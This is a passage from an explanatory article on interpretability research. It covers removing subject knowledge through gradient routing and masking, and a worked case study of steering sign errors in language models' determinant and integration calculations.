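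To remove a topic, Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to a small model, routed chosen words from stories about forests and trees to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. They also found that related knowledge tends to end up in the same place as the routed words, which they call absorption. When they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension too. Absorption matters because nobody can label every relevant sentence in a large training set.

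In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed selective gradient masking, the improved version that Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. Here too, biology articles from Wikipedia could change only a few reserved weights in each layer, but the team set those weights to zero after training.

They compared the result with models trained without the biology articles. The table gives each loss as a share of training compute, so a loss of 5% means the model does as well as a normal one trained with 5% less compute.

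| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking, then removal | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Training without biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Training without biology or related articles | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative figures are gains, because leaving out some articles freed compute for the rest.

Removing the reserved weights almost eliminated the model's knowledge of biology and did little damage to its general knowledge. The forgetting was also hard to reverse. When the team retrained the model on biology, it needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model's performance, the same number as the model trained without biology or related articles. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 50.

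Related subjects lost 38% even though the site was fixed in advance. Some of that loss is intended, because articles on medicine and chemistry contain biology that the model was also supposed to forget. But a researcher who judged the removal by its effect on medicine could easily conclude that it targeted the wrong weights.

These results show that interventions at a right site can have few side effects on general knowledge. They are weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the training was designed to produce that outcome. They also don't show how often interventions at wrong sites have few side effects. Removing an equally small random part of each layer might well do little general damage, but it probably wouldn't remove the biology knowledge either, so the two removals couldn't be compared at equal effect on the target.

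The approach seems to work in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave models separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. The lost ability was also harder to restore by fine-tuning than it is after ordinary unlearning.

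### How far planted knowledge resembles natural knowledge

Planting a fact in chosen weights establishes where the fact is stored. Other layers still have to recognize the question and put the fact into words, so an intervention on those layers could also block the answer. The planted weights are therefore the right location for testing a claim about storage, but they are only part of the mechanism that produces the answer.

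The planted facts may also be easier to confine than an ability such as addition, because a phone number is arbitrary and follows from nothing else the model knows. Even so, models in LACUNA memorized less personal data when each group could change only 5% of the weights, and at 1% or 2% they didn't memorize enough to be usable. Lee and colleagues chose 10% because training then worked about as well as with all the weights, but they acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to models trained normally.

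The problem is more serious for a whole subject. Before Shilov and colleagues removed the reserved weights, their model knew biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. A looser version, which let biology articles change more of the network, reduced that shortfall to 30%. But the knowledge it learned in this more normal way was harder to remove, and removal caused a loss on biology of 88% instead of 99%.

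Knowledge already in a model is even harder to confine. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) added removable parts to an already trained model and used gradient masking to send hazardous material to them. The masking kept new material out of the original weights but did not move the knowledge already there, so the model still answered 68.4% of questions correctly on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, after the parts were removed. Two further techniques that pushed existing knowledge towards the removable parts lowered this only to 64.3%.

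The high rate of clean results at wrong sites is more likely to carry over to ordinary models than the low rate of damage at right sites. Random regions also did well when Lee and colleagues trained the facts into all the weights, so the clean results at wrong sites don't depend on planting the facts in a chosen location. The clean removals at right sites, however, depend on training that kept the target separate from everything else.

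## A worked case: steering sign errors in mathematics

Language models sometimes get a long calculation right except for one plus or minus sign. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) looked for the layers that produce the wrong sign and tried to change that sign by steering. They counted both the errors they changed and the correct answers they broke, so the study is good practice for the whole test.

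### One wrong sign

One of the two tasks is to calculate the determinant of a 4×4 grid of numbers. The standard method combines four terms with alternating signs (plus, minus, plus, minus). In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B should have added a third term of −120 but subtracted it. This raised the total by 240, so the model answered 323 instead of 83. The other task is integration by parts, a method from calculus that uses the formula

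∫u dv = uv − ∫v du

Each use of the formula introduces a minus sign that the model can lose or misapply.

Stronger models rarely make these mistakes. The determinant task comes from *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026), an earlier benchmark by the same team. On that benchmark, the four weakest of ten models made 221 of the 270 sign errors, and Gemini 3 Pro made none.

For the steering study, the team collected 3,253 solutions from five models, some correct and some with a sign error. They used 1,000 to choose the layers, the steering direction and the pass marks, and held out the other 2,253 for testing. They replayed each solution as the model wrote it, stopped just before the sign, and compared the model's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) for minus and plus. The lead of the written sign is its logit minus the other sign's logit. A lead of 1 makes the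 written sign about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a lead of 7 about 1,100 times.

### Locating the sign

To find where each model selects a sign, Agarwal and colleagues converted the residual stream after every layer into logits, as if that layer were the last. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70–100% of errors with a final lead of at least 2, depending on the model and task. They then measured how much each MLP layer added directly to the lead and chose two or three late layers per model. For Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, they chose layers 77 and 79.

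This is good evidence about which layers write the sign, but weaker evidence about why the sign is wrong. Most correct signs also peaked late, as did the signs in simple subtraction problems in four of the five models. The method detects only information that already favours one output token over another. If a model miscounted the terms in an early layer, the mistake could remain in a form the method can't detect until the late layers turned it into a sign.

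### The intervention

The "sign direction" comes from the model's output weights, which turn the residual stream into logits. The team subtracted the weights for plus from the weights for minus, rescaled the result and gave it a length of 1. If h is an MLP layer's output and d is the sign direction, the intervention replaces h with

h − α(h · d)d

Here α is the dose. A dose of 1 removes the part of the layer's output along the sign direction. A dose of 3, which the team used for its main results, turns a strength of c along that direction into −2c, so a push towards either sign becomes a push twice as strong towards the other. The team intervened at two late layers at once, only at the position just before the sign.

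### What the team fixed in advance

Before testing each model on the held-out cases, the team recorded six predictions with numerical pass marks:

- The lead of the written sign peaks late.
- The chosen layers push towards the written sign.
- One direction separates minus from plus.
- Removing that direction shrinks the lead.
- Correct answers respond in a way specified for each model.
- Steering flips errors, while a random direction does not.

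For Phi-4, the team predicted that the interventions would have little or no effect. They withdrew one pass mark for Gemma before measuring anything, which left 29 checks. Of these, 23 passed, five failed narrowly and one failed clearly.

The 23 passes don't all support the same theory. Three count as passes because the team predicted failures for Phi-4 and those failures occurred, and the team labelled one of Llama's passes as exploratory. The pass marks were based on the first 1,000 cases, so Phi-4's passes show that its resistance carried over to new problems, but not that anyone could have predicted that resistance from the location.

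The 29 checks also left out the most important prediction about side effects, that correct minus signs would break while correct plus signs survived. For Mistral-Small, the team predicted that at least 40% of correct answers would break, but didn't separate the two signs.

### The results at dose 3

These figures combine both batches of cases. A sign counts as flipped or broken if the other sign takes the lead.

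| Model | Task | Wrong minus flipped | Wrong plus flipped | Correct minus broken | Correct plus broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Determinants | 42/121 | 29/68 | 131/138 | 0/72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Integration | 21/26 | 0/13 | 24/24 | 0/46 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Determinants | 11/39 | 0/104 | 66/159 | 0/29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Integration | 13/35 | No cases | 0/50 | No cases |
| Gemma-3-27B | Determinants | 33/84 | 2/131 | 74/126 | 6/62 |
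| Gemma-3-27B | Integration | 33/61 | 0/79 | 64/175 | 0/25 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Determinants | 62/185 | 21/38 | 92/147 | 42/53 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Integration | 69/91 | 2/11 | 86/114 | 79/85 |
| Phi-4-14B | Determinants | 6/173 | 1/30 | 2/176 | 1/23 |
| Phi-4-14B | Integration | 4/108 | 0/8 | 0/130 | 0/66 |

On determinants, the intervention flipped 28–39% of the wrong minus signs in every model except Phi-4, so the side effects in the other four models can be roughly compared. It broke no correct plus signs in Llama or Qwen, 10% in Gemma and 79% in Mistral-Small. Gemma's figures deserve less weight because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the team chose that model's steered layers before or after seeing the held-out data.

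### Llama: a direction for minus, not for errors

The paper's abstract reports that steering flipped 13 of Llama's 14 held-out minus errors in integration and broke none of 72 correct plus signs. Those 72 signs come from determinants, but steering also broke none of the 46 correct plus signs in integration. It did break 155 of the 162 correct minus signs across the two tasks.

Whether this damage is a side effect depends on what the direction is supposed to represent. If the claim is that it represents "this sign is wrong", steering should leave correct minus signs intact, and breaking 96% of them refutes the claim. If the claim is that it represents "minus", the damage follows from the claim, and the survival of correct minus signs would have counted against the intervention. Agarwal and colleagues accept the second reading, and the evidence favours it. Under either reading, the intervention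 is harmful for someone who only wants better answers.

The entailed change is only weak evidence for the location, though, because the way the team built the direction makes that change likely. Pushing against the output weights for minus makes minus less likely whether or not minus is correct. For example, *Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic* added the output weights for the correct digit at the last layer of a small Qwen model. At a high enough strength, this fixed every sum without using any theory of how the model adds.

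On determinants, the intervention flipped 29 of Llama's 68 wrong plus signs, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that it removes minus signs. This is probably because layer 79 strengthens whichever sign the model is about to write, so reversing its output works against plus as well. But that doesn't explain why all 72 correct plus signs survived. They may have had larger leads over minus, in which case their survival is weak evidence of selectivity. Reporting how far the lead moved in those 72 cases would help to settle this.

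Models may still represent errors somewhere else. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on a small Gemma model. The probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model would get the first digit of a sum right. In word problems, asking the model to redo only the flagged steps fixed up to 11% of the wrong ones and broke none of the correct ones. A similar probe might be used to choose when to apply the sign direction, so that correct minus signs stay unchanged.

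### Mistral-Small: damage in every group

In Mistral-Small, the intervention flipped or broke signs in all four groups. General disturbance probably wasn't the cause, because a random direction of the same size broke none of the 122 held-out correct determinants. Small leads are a better explanation. The median lead in the first batch of errors was between 0.5 and 3 logits, so even a modest push could change the sign.

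The results support the claim that the direction controls the sign in Mistral-Small, but not the claim that it affects only minus. The damage could mean that the team chose the wrong layers, but small leads would produce the same damage at the right layers.

### Phi-4: a large push and few flips

The intervention changed Phi-4's logits a lot, even though Phi-4 looks almost unchanged in the table. On determinants, it lowered the lead of wrong minus signs by 8.8 logits on average, nearly twice the 4.5 in Llama. Phi-4's wrong signs remained because their leads were so large before the intervention. In the first batch of determinant errors, the median lead was roughly 5.5 to 7.5 logits in Gemma, Llama and Qwen but 17.8 in Phi-4, which makes the wrong sign about 54 million times as likely as the right one.

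Agarwal and colleagues attribute Phi-4's resistance partly to redundancy. Fifteen late MLP layers push towards the written sign on determinants, and the two steered layers supply only 19% of that push. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen with their averages lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits. Other parts of the network may have compensated, as in self-repair. The averages may also have preserved the push, because Phi-4 wrote a minus in 86% of its determinant errors and an average over those cases would still favour minus.

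Higher doses did work on Phi-4. At a dose of 12, steering one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and steering another flipped 29 of 40 integration errors. To compare Phi-4 fairly with Llama, we would need to know how many correct answers break in each model at doses that flip the same share of errors, but the paper reports Phi-4's broken answers only up to a dose of 3.

### Random directions, control layers and random layers

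The random direction flipped one of 923 wrong minus signs across the five models and made no correct answers wrong. This rules out general disturbance as the explanation for the steering effect, but outperforming a random direction is only weak evidence that the intervention targets the right mechanism.

The team also subtracted the sign direction at layers in the middle of each network. In Llama, a dose of 2 lowered the average lead by 1.83 logits at layer 79 and by 0.02 at layer 50. But the subtraction is proportional to what a layer already writes along the direction, so it hardly changes the output of a layer that writes little along it. The control therefore confirms that layer 50 doesn't write the sign, but it doesn't show that an equally large push at layer 50 would fail.

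A random-site control gives better evidence about location. The team removed the sign direction from five chosen MLP layers together, at a dose of 1, and compared the result with 40 random sets of five layers. These are the average changes in the lead for held-out determinant errors:

| Model | Chosen layers | Random layers, average | Random layers, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.25 | −0.67 | −1.42 to +0.16 |
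| Qwen | −2.52 | −0.42 | −1.47 to +0.17 |
| Gemma | −1.24 | +0.49 | −0.36 to +1.31 |
| Mistral-Small | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.57 to +0.16 |
| Phi-4 | −0.19 | −2.70 | −4.47 to −1.27 |

The chosen layers beat every random set in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. In Mistral-Small they did no better than typical random layers, and in Phi-4 they did worse than all 40 sets.

This weakens the paper's main conclusion that localization doesn't imply steerability, which extends the gap Hase and colleagues found between causal tracing and editing. Agarwal and colleagues call Phi-4 the best-localized model because its leads peaked late most consistently (in 97% of determinant errors and 100% of integration errors). A late peak shows only how deep in the network the sign appears, though, and Phi-4's chosen layers failed the random-site control. The results are a good reason not to treat a late peak as a localization,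 but they don't show that a site can pass a random-site control and still resist steering.

### Reading the damage alone

Breaking few correct answers does not show that an intervention has found the right mechanism. The intervention broke under 1% of all correct answers in Phi-4, compared with 28% in Qwen, 37% in Gemma, 55% in Llama and 75% in Mistral-Small. But in Phi-4 it also flipped only 4% of the wrong minus signs, and the chosen layers did worse than random ones.

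Llama's 55% is also misleading because it depends on the mix of signs in the test. It would have been 0% with only plus signs and 96% with only minus signs.

Qwen's integration results are the most misleading because they make the intervention look specific to errors. It flipped 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and broke none of 50 correct ones, but even a dose of 1 lowered the lead of those correct signs by 2.59 logits on average. On determinants, the same method broke 66 of 159 correct minus signs. The correct integration answers probably survived because their leads were large enough.

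### What the study didn't measure

Agarwal and colleagues didn't test general knowledge, language or any ability outside these calculations. They intervened at only one position in a replayed solution, so their results can't show what would happen if someone steered the model throughout its answer. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense and aspect at every generated token. They found that side effects such as changes of topic and degenerate text depended on the strength, location and duration of steering.

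When the models wrote freely in a small test, the results matched the replayed ones. But at high doses the solutions often ended without a final answer the team could score, so they couldn't run this test at scale. Those missing answers may be a serious side effect. A model might also correct a flipped sign later, since McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself in 3.8% of responses after steering had pushed it off topic.

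Even at the replayed position, the lead compares only plus with minus, so a third token could have become the most likely without changing the score. Measuring KL divergence there would detect this. The team could also let each model continue from the changed sign without further steering, to see how many flips correct the final answer.
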